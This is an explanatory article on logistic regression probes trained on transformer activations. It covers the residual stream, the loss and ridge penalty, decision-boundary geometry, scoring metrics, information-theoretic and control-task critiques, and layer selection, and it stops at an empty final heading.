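# Logistic regression probes in transformer layers and what their decision boundaries show

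## What a logistic regression probe is and how it is trained

A logistic regression probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Its input is a list of numbers recorded inside the transformer while it processes a text. Its output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to have some property, such as being a true statement or a favourable review. Training leaves the transformer unchanged and adjusts only the probe's parameters, which are one weight for each input number and a single offset.

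Language models hold their internal states as long lists of numbers with no labels attached, and a probe is a cheap way to find out whether those numbers vary with something a person can name. Logistic regression cuts the space of internal states with one flat boundary. (Researchers also train probes that can bend the boundary, at the price of a classifier that does more of the work itself.)

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

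A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. For example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model keeps a separate vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. At first the vector reflects little more than the token itself. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook), and each layer updates the vector at every position.

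A transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention moves information between positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the usual left-to-right language model, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at the second word of a sentence cannot reflect how the sentence ends. This matters when choosing which position to probe.

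Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which gives the one-line rule in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feedforward update

The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, h, and has d entries. Small models have a d in the hundreds and large ones in the tens of thousands. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers and d = 4,096 therefore yields 4,000 activations (one per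 layer and position), each with 4,096 entries.

Logistic regression is a reasonable way to look for concepts in a transformer's activations, partly because the model itself reads from and writes to the residual stream in a largely linear way. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, if one sets aside a normalisation step, and the model's final prediction of the next token is a linear classifier with one class per token in the vocabulary. A linear probe applies the same kind of operation to a different label. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is then no particular reason for a concept such as truth to sit in one coordinate, so a probe that takes a weighted sum of all d coordinates makes more sense than a search for a single one. A given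 concept may not lie along a straight direction, but these are good reasons to try a linear probe first.

### The recipe

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the full training procedure. It examines whether language models represent a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differs from the distinction between likely and unlikely ones.

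Training a probe starts with collecting labelled texts. Wang and colleagues sampled 50,000 sentences from two general collections and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five tokens, or shuffling five consecutive tokens. They labelled the originals 1 and the damaged copies 0. A language model judged a sample of 5,000 pairs and found 93.72% of the damaged sentences ungrammatical, so roughly one in sixteen was still acceptable English and had the wrong label.

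Next the researcher runs each text through the frozen model and stores h at a chosen layer and position. "Frozen" means that training the probe adjusts only w and b, not the model's own weights. Since the model does not change, one pass over the texts is enough, and the probe can then train on the saved values, which is much faster. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 images a second through their network but read the saved values for about 6,000 a second from disk.

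The choice of token position depends on the concept. Wang and colleagues used the last token of the sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because attention at that point can draw on the whole sentence. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), in which models rated statements, used the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its rating. For truth probes, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token, all tokens separately and the average over tokens, and the average worked best.

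To choose a layer, researchers usually fit one probe per layer and compare them. Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers generally did best. The truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, used layer 33.

The next step is to fit w and b using the formulas below. The last step is to test the probe on texts not used in the fitting. This test is necessary because, with fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of the examples, even a random one, so accuracy on the training texts is almost uninformative.

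The test set can also leak when a researcher uses it to choose a layer. If they fit 40 probes and report the layer with the best test score, some of that score is luck. Wang and colleagues held back 20% of their synthetic sentences for choosing the layer and the penalty, then tested the chosen probe on separate benchmarks with human judgments of grammar. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, fitted 7,744 classifiers with settings fixed beforehand, and its main results cover every layer rather than only the best one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. It kept all trials that share a passage in the same part, so the probe could not score well by memorising the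 passage.

### The formula, the loss and the penalty

The probe itself is one line:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the weight vector, with d entries, and w·h is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. The bias b shifts this sum up or down. The result, z = w·h + b, is called the logit and can be any real number. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a probability p between 0 and 1. The logit equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*), so a logit of 0 means even odds and a logit of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1.

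Training needs a measure of how wrong the probe is. Write y = 1 for an example with the concept and y = 0 for one without. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each example. When y = 1, the loss is −ln p, which is near zero if p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. When y = 0, the loss is −ln(1 − p), which is near zero if p is near 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review that the classifier gives a 0.70 chance of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative.

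The full training objective adds a ridge penalty:

average of L over the training examples + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α ≥ 0 sets how much they cost. Suppose some coordinate happens to predict the label perfectly in the training texts. Cross-entropy alone would push its weight up forever, since every increase makes the right answers a bit more confident. The penalty puts a stop to this. It also affects which boundary the training settles on.

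The strength of the penalty is easy to misread because some papers report α, where larger means a stronger penalty, and others report its inverse C, where larger means a weaker one. The arithmetic study used C = 1. The researchers who trained the truth probes tried α from 0.000001 to 10,000 and settled on 0.0001. Some objectives average the loss over the examples and others sum it, so the same α can be a much stronger penalty relative to the loss in one paper than in another.

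The fitting algorithm starts from w = 0 and b = 0 and repeatedly takes small steps that lower the objective. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to one weight w_j is (p − y)h_j, the error times the input, so an example the probe already classifies correctly with confidence barely changes the weights. The objective is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Two people with the same activations, labels and penalty should therefore get the same probe, which is not true of most deep learning models.

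Two adjustments are common, and the arithmetic study used both. The first standardises each coordinate of h by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training texts only. Without this, the penalty falls more heavily on coordinates with a small range, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. The second weights the examples so that both classes count equally in the loss, even when one is much rarer.

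### The boundary and a worked example

If the probe predicts "yes" whenever p is above 0.5, it predicts "yes" whenever the logit, w·h + b, is above 0. The decision boundary is the set of activations where w·h + b = 0. This is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane (a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions) in d dimensions.

The boundary is always perpendicular to w. Any two activations h₁ and h₂ on the boundary satisfy w·h₁ + b = w·h₂ + b = 0, so w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0. This means w is at right angles to h₁ − h₂, which can be any direction along the boundary. An activation's signed distance from the boundary is its logit divided by the length of w, and the sign shows which side it is on.

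In a toy model with d = 2, w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the boundary is the line 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 = 0, where h₁ and h₂ are now the two coordinates of a single activation. The line passes through (0, −1) and (1, 1). For the activation (2, 1), the logit is 2·2 − 1·1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. The length of w is √5, about 2.24, so the activation lies 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89 from the boundary. The nearest point on the line is (1.2, 1.4), which is reached from (2, 1) by moving in the direction opposite to w.

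Doubling the weights and bias gives w = (4, −2) and b = −2. The boundary equation becomes 4h₁ − 2h₂ − 2 = 0, which describes the same line, so the activation (2, 1) is still 0.89 away from it. But the activation's logit is now 4, and its probability is 0.98.

| Activation | Logit | Probability | Distance from boundary | Probability after doubling w and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
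| (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.89, on the "no" side | 0.02 |

Multiplying w and b by the same number greater than 1 keeps every activation on the same side of the boundary, but moves the probability of every activation off the boundary closer to 0 or 1. The boundary's position depends on the direction of w and the ratio of b to the length of w. The length of w determines how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1 as an activation moves away from the boundary.

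The training objective sets the length of w. If (2, 1) has the label 1, doubling its logit lowers its cross-entropy from 0.13 to 0.02. (If the label is 0, the loss rises from 2.13 to 4.02.) Doubling also raises ‖w‖² from 5 to 20. If all the training examples had the logit 2 in the direction of their correct label, then with α = 0.01 the penalty would rise by 0.15, from 0.05 to 0.20. This is more than the 0.11 saved on cross-entropy, so the shorter w would give the lower total loss. With α = 0.001 the penalty would rise by only 0.015, from 0.005 to 0.02, so the longer w would. A probability of 0.98 can thus depend a good deal on the researcher's choice of α, and one has to check separately whether such probabilities match real frequencies (calibration).

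The threshold can also be changed. Someone who wants fewer false alarms might accept a "yes" only above p = 0.88. In the original example, that moves the boundary 0.89 units in the direction of w, to the parallel line where the logit equals 2.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a million tweets, 100 of which are about a company's pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100 tweets about pie.

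Balanced accuracy fixes this by averaging the share of positive examples the probe gets right and the share of negative examples it gets right. The pie classifier gets 0% of the positives and 100% of the negatives right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

Both measures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often written AUC), does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two positives have logits 2 and 0.5 and two negatives have logits 1 and −1. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 5 to b would make the probe classify all four examples as positive, and accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%, but the order of the scores and the AUROC would stay the same.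 AUROC is therefore a good measure of whether a direction separates two classes, but it doesn't measure whether the boundary is in the right place along that direction.

Whether a probe beats its baseline can depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on English sentences and tested it on other languages, using the probability the model assigns to each sentence as the baseline. On Dutch, with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had the higher AUROC, 0.65 against 0.62. The Dutch benchmark also comes in pairs of minimally different sentences, and the probe did worse at picking the good sentence in each pair, 0.77 against 0.84. Sentence probability works well when the two sentences are otherwise the same. AUROC compares every good sentence with every bad one, including sentences of different lengths and subjects, whose probabilities vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

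### Where the method came from

By 2015, researchers were training classifiers on word vectors to predict properties of grammar and meaning (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The word "probe" and much of the thinking behind it come from Alain and Bengio, who worked on image networks. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a system without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes, they fitted a probe after each block of layers. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last.

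Linear probes can classify images more accurately from later layers, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio concluded that the form of the information improves with depth. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. A linear probe therefore measures how much of the information is in a form that a linear classifier can use.

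Alain and Bengio hoped that probes would show what each layer contributes and reveal faults that the overall loss hides. They tested this on a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half. Language researchers later adopted the method and expected more from it. According to Belinkov's review, early work took high accuracy to mean that the model had encoded a property and low accuracy to mean that it had not. Some researchers also thought that a linear probe in particular would find the features the network itself relies on.

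### What a good score leaves open

A probe's high score does not establish that training put the concept in the layer, because random layers can also make a property easier to read off. On a simple handwritten-digit recognition task, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

The damaged sentences of Wang and colleagues are ungrammatical, but they are also strange, and many make no sense. A probe could use any of these properties to separate them from the originals. To test for this, the team used sentences that were all grammatical and differed only in plausibility. The probe did clearly worse on these than the model's sentence probabilities, as one would expect if it tracks grammar.

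A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished and without using the model's outputs. Belinkov considers this the main limitation of the method. A concept could be perfectly readable at layer 20 while no later layer uses it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the researchers inject one of nine sentences into the model's internal states, train a probe to identify the sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt, and compare the probe's answer with the model's answer at the same token. When the probe is right and the model is wrong, the information was available in the activation but did not reach the model's answer.

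## When a concept counts as present in a layer

When a probe does well at layer 20, researchers often write that layer 20 "encodes" the concept. This can mean that the activations carry information about the concept, so that knowing them would in principle help someone guess the label. It can mean that a linear rule, such as a logistic regression probe, can extract the concept. Or it can mean that the concept is easier to extract than arbitrary labels, in which case the probe's success reflects the layer as well as the probe's own ability to learn.

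A layer can contain complete information about a concept that a logistic regression probe cannot use. Suppose a toy layer has a single coordinate h, which is 0 for the half of all texts that have the concept. For the other half, h is −1 or 1, equally often. Knowing h is enough to know the label, but the probe's probability can only rise or only fall as h grows. Any slope that improves the fit at −1 or 1 worsens it more at the other value, so the best fit is w = 0, which gives every text a probability of 0.5. If the next layer writes the absolute value of h into a new coordinate, a probe on that coordinate can separate the classes perfectly, although the new coordinate adds no information about the text.

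A linear probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept. If the activations identify each word, a probe with enough weights can learn many different labellings of words, including random ones.

### The argument that a perfect probe measures the text

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no label that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is almost always "no" has an entropy near 0. The mutual information between a concept T and the activations R is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

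I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, and H(T | R) is the average entropy that remains once the activations are known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate the difference between the two, which is the mutual information between the label and the activations. An awkward consequence is that the activations cannot contain more information about the label than the input sentence does.

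1. To ask how much a layer encodes a concept is to ask for the mutual information between the layer's activations and the concept.
2. A probe gives a lower limit on that quantity. Its average cross-entropy on new texts is at least H(T | R), and the excess is the probe's own estimation error. If a balanced concept has 1 bit of entropy and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.43 bits (0.30 with natural logarithms), the mutual information is at least 0.57 bits. A more accurate probe gives a tighter limit, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex.
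3. The model computes its activations from the text S by a fixed rule. By the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a variable can add information about anything else, I(T; R) is at most I(T; S).
4. Different texts produce different activations. Someone with a large enough lookup table could then recover the text from the activations. That recovery is itself a computation, so I(T; S) is at most I(T; R).

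Together, the two inequalities imply that I(T; R) equals I(T; S). Every layer, including those of an untrained network, therefore contains exactly as much information about the concept as the text does. A perfect probe would measure how well the text determines the concept, not any property of the model.

Pimentel and colleagues argued that different texts are vanishingly unlikely to produce the same activation, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuous space has far more points than that. This assumption needs support because transformers contain steps, such as normalisation, that can map many inputs to one output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave it stronger support in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that in a standard left-to-right transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts have probability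 zero of producing the same last-token activation, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same activation in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

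The assumption that different prompts produce different activations holds up, but the differences can be small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart. The theorem guarantees that the right lookup table exists, but not that a later layer, or a probe of any reasonable size, could do the same job.

In the 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues trained deep networks as probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) on multilingual BERT, an early transformer, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, and their best probe on fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, left 0.39. In Turkish, the BERT probe left more uncertainty than the fastText probe, 0.36 bits compared with 0.23. Perfect probes would never leave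 more uncertainty for BERT than for fastText, because a BERT activation determines which word it belongs to and therefore determines the fastText vector too. The Turkish BERT activations therefore contained information about part of speech that even a large network chosen from 50 candidates did not extract.

The argument's logic is sound, but its opening premise is questionable. It treats "how much does the layer encode?" as a question about information in this unlimited sense, while most people who train probes want to know whether the layer holds the concept in a form that something could readily use. Pimentel and colleagues granted this. They accepted that BERT may make syntax easier to extract than it is from a string of words, noted that almost nobody had defined "easier", and asked that future work do so.

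### Usable information

One definition had come out the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of intercepted messages in code. By the standard definition, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To everybody else it is noise. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer can use:

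I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the family V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest that any can reach without X. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so that H_V(Y | X) is never higher than H_V(Y | ∅). Logistic regression meets this requirement because setting w = 0 leaves a constant prediction that depends only on b.

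If V is the set of all logistic regression probes, usable information measures how well a linear rule can extract the concept. In the toy layer above, where h is −1, 0 or 1, the usable information is 0 bits, because no probe in V does better than always predicting a probability of 0.5. In the next layer it is 1 bit. If V is instead a family of small neural networks that can compute an absolute value, the usable information is 1 bit in both layers, the same as the ordinary mutual information. For a real layer, researchers estimate usable information by subtracting the probe's cross-entropy on test texts from the entropy of the label.

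Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, more cautiously says that the inequality still holds, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Either way, the argument that every layer is equivalent fails, so comparing layers makes sense again.

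Restricting the family of predictors also makes information easier to estimate. Ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate when the variables have many dimensions, as activations do. For a restricted family, Xu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the estimation error. With linear predictors whose weights cannot exceed a fixed size, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

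The answer now depends on the probe family V, so the claim that layer 20 holds 0.6 bits of usable information about truth is incomplete unless V is specified. Linear probes are a natural choice because the model's own layers read the residual stream through linear projections. But a layer applies nonlinear functions after that projection, so it can pick up a concept that no linear probe can read, as the second layer of the toy model does. Linear readability is therefore reasonable to measure, but it is only a proxy for what the next layer could use.

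### Description length

Another reply allows the probe to be as complex as it likes but counts that complexity against it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. With a probe, a label given probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total, called the description length, includes the bits needed to convey it.

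The online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block. A concept that a probe can learn from a few examples gets a short code.

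Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 balanced yes/no labels, sending the first 100 plainly, which takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on each remaining text, the other 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the concept is harder to learn and the probability is only 0.6, they take 0.737 bits each, and the total is about 763. Both probes might reach 95% accuracy after training on all 1,000 examples, in which case comparing final accuracies would miss the difference. The method works with logistic regression without modification, since it only requires refitting the probe on growing subsets and adding up the losses.

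Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units the probe does not need. The two codes gave similar results.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" (2020) tested code length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels given a layer's representations, on ELMo. ELMo is a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, the design that transformers replaced. The paper also probed a copy of ELMo with random weights above its word embeddings. For parts of speech in the first layer, the probe reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained model and 95.7% on the random one, but the code length was 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one, about 50% more. The labels were much easier to learn from the trained model, but the difference in accuracy was small because both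 scores were already near 100%.

### Control tasks

Neither usable information nor description length includes a baseline for how well a probe would do on a concept the model has no reason to represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had proposed one a year earlier, also on ELMo, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task by itself.

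A control task keeps the texts and the set of possible labels but assigns the labels arbitrarily. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags, drawn at the same rates as in the real data, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" got the adverb tag, every "dog" was labeled an adverb. To do well, a probe must identify the word from its activation and recall the tag assigned to it. It can only guess the tags of words that never occur in training, which limits the accuracy it can reach. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

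Hewitt and Liang's control gives each word a fixed random label, so a probe can memorise the labels and apply them to new texts. Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a different control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used it for probes that sort prompts into three classes according to the state of the evidence in them. On thirteen recent models, accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to an average of 0.332, or chance. This is a useful check that no labels leak from training to test, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new texts, so even a huge network would score at chance.

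These results are for part-of-speech tagging on the first layer of ELMo. The linear probe is multiclass logistic regression, with one weight vector per tag.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
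| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network scored within a tenth of a point of each other on real tags, but the network beat the linear probe by more than 20 points on made-up tags. The network could therefore have reached its 97.3% on real tags largely by recognising words and remembering their usual tags. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the made-up tags, much more than many people would expect from a simple probe. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the large network did slightly better on made-up labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

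Hewitt and Liang also found that the neural network probe tended to mislabel proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural proper nouns. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They guess that the network combined two cues, plurality and being a name, into a category that the activations did not mark. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the materials.

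Transformers have since replaced ELMo, so the exact percentages are of historical interest, but the method is still current. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, includes control-task baselines in its standards for probing studies, along with a preference for the simplest probe that works.

### What control accuracy depends on

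Pimentel and colleagues objected from the start to choosing probes for high selectivity. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common tag for new words. Selecting for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and it is not clear why that is a virtue, since people learn a great deal of language by memorising words. Pimentel and colleagues also read the mislabelled plurals differently, as a sign that researchers should use better probes rather than weaker ones. This fits their premise that probing estimates total information. But a probe that can memorise a lookup table is a problem for someone who wants to know the format of the information.

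A more serious objection concerns what the control measures. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that no representation can encode random labels, so only the probe can be learning them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 Small by running the same control on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. Besides the usual probes, they tried prompting, which trains a short sequence of input vectors placed before the sentence so that the frozen model itself outputs the tag.

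| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, control tags | Random model, real tags | Random model, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Between the trained model and the random one, accuracy on the control tags drops by 13 points for the logistic regression probe and by 24 for the neural network. Trained activations evidently make it easier to tell words apart, which raises control accuracy. The two baselines, control tags and a random model, lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression, but it learns almost nothing from the random model,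 where always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6%.

So selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, which weakens the idea that control accuracy isolates the probe's contribution. Low selectivity still means that word identity could explain the probe's score, and researchers have to rule that out before claiming more.

Selectivity can also be misleading when the real labels depend little on individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two language models through training and found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two grammatical properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's structure. Both depend more on context than on the word itself, so a random label fixed to each word was easier to predict than the true one. The negative values do not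 show that the models failed to represent these properties, and selectivity rose steadily during training. For tasks about short word sequences, by contrast, selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score, because the test sequences never appeared in training and the control probe did worse than a constant guess.

Controls are harder to design for properties of whole sentences, such as truth. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit word-level properties, where there is something to memorise. Most sentences occur only once in a dataset, so giving each a random label amounts to shuffling the labels. One solution is to identify a shortcut the probe might use and build the control around it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success on a task from single activations. Success rates differ between positions,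 so a probe could do well just by inferring an activation's position. One control therefore gave every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, a margin that position alone could not have produced.

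### Reading scores layer by layer

When probe scores rise from layer to layer, a linear rule can use more of the information about the concept, but the total information across all positions does not increase. The same is true of Alain and Bengio's image networks.

Before any attention, the activation at the last token of a sentence reflects only that token, so a rise in probe accuracy over the first layer or so can mean that information has arrived from elsewhere in the text. Voita and Titov found that the code for part-of-speech labels was about twice as long on ELMo's word embeddings as on its first context-sensitive layer, which they attributed to information that a single word's embedding does not contain. For last-token probes, the arrival of new information soon stops being a possible explanation. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, the last token's first-layer activation already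 distinguished every prompt. A rise between, say, layers 5 and 20 means that the model has converted information it already had into a format that is easier to read.

Probe performance in image networks improved almost all the way to the output, but in language models it often peaks earlier and then falls. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes a program, whether the program will be correct, and found that AUROC peaked before the final block and then declined. The paper suggests that the last layers shift from representing general meaning to choosing the next token. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for social bias in text. On its harder, mixed data, the last layer was never the best, and switching to the best one raised AUROC by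 0.9 to 6.0 points. The best layer was often the first or second, probably because particular words reveal the bias and early layers represent words most clearly. Such an early peak is a reason to suspect that the probe is detecting vocabulary.

Accuracy and selectivity can rank two layers differently. Using a linear probe for parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the word embeddings. A word's identity is a strong hint to its part of speech, so a probe on that layer can use it to predict the label.

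Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with a larger probe and measured description length. The control labels took 515,000 bits on the first layer and 717,000 on the second, which fits the idea that words become harder to identify in higher layers. But the real labels also took fewer bits on the first layer, 96,000 against 115,000. Parts of speech are therefore easier to read from the first layer, and some of that ease may come from recognising words. Which layer "represents" parts of speech better depends on whether the researcher objects to the probe using word identity. Accuracy ranked the layers differently depending on the random seed. With one seed the larger probe scored 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second, and with another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%.

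### Picking the best layer

The highest accuracy among many layers tends to overstate that layer's true accuracy, especially when the test set is small. Suppose 40 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and if the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 86% on average. With 5,000 test examples, it would score about 81%. In practice, neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples wrong, so the overestimate is smaller.

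Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates its score, by amounts that vary a lot between studies. The largest estimate among recent studies comes from models of brain recordings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared layers chosen on the test set with layers chosen on separate validation data, over 36 combinations of dataset, model and initialisation. Choosing on the test set raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer scored higher than the model's output when the layer was chosen on the test set, but clearly lower when it was chosen on validation data.

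The inflation is mostly smaller for language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) fitted logistic regression probes at twelve layers per model and put the inflation at 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no consistent bias from a related choice, the number of dimensions its probes used. Still, avoiding the bias takes little extra effort. The code-correctness study used nested cross-validation, which picks the layer inside each training set and scores it only on data not used to pick it. Over 50 random splits, this procedure picked layer 30 in 16 and layer 29 in 13, with the rest spread over other layers. So even an unbiased procedure may find no single best layer, and claiming that a concept "lives" at layer 30 would read too much into the peak of a nearly flat curve.

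### What a low score rules out

A low score means that the fitting procedure, with its data and penalty, found no good linear rule at that layer and token position. The concept may still be there in a nonlinear form, like the toy coordinate with values −1, 0 and 1, or it may be at another token or layer. There may also have been too few examples, as in the Turkish result, where a network failed to find information that BERT's activations must contain. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

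Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 on coreference, the question of whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Their logistic regression probe scored 81.2%, compared with 78.3% for always guessing the more common answer. The small neural network reached 87.1% and prompting reached 90.5%, which suggests that GPT-2 tracks coreference better than the logistic regression score alone would indicate. The logistic regression probe read only the last layer, while the network could use a weighted mix of all the layers, so it is unclear how much of the difference between them came from the network's curved boundary and how much from its choice of layers.

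## Which boundary the training picks

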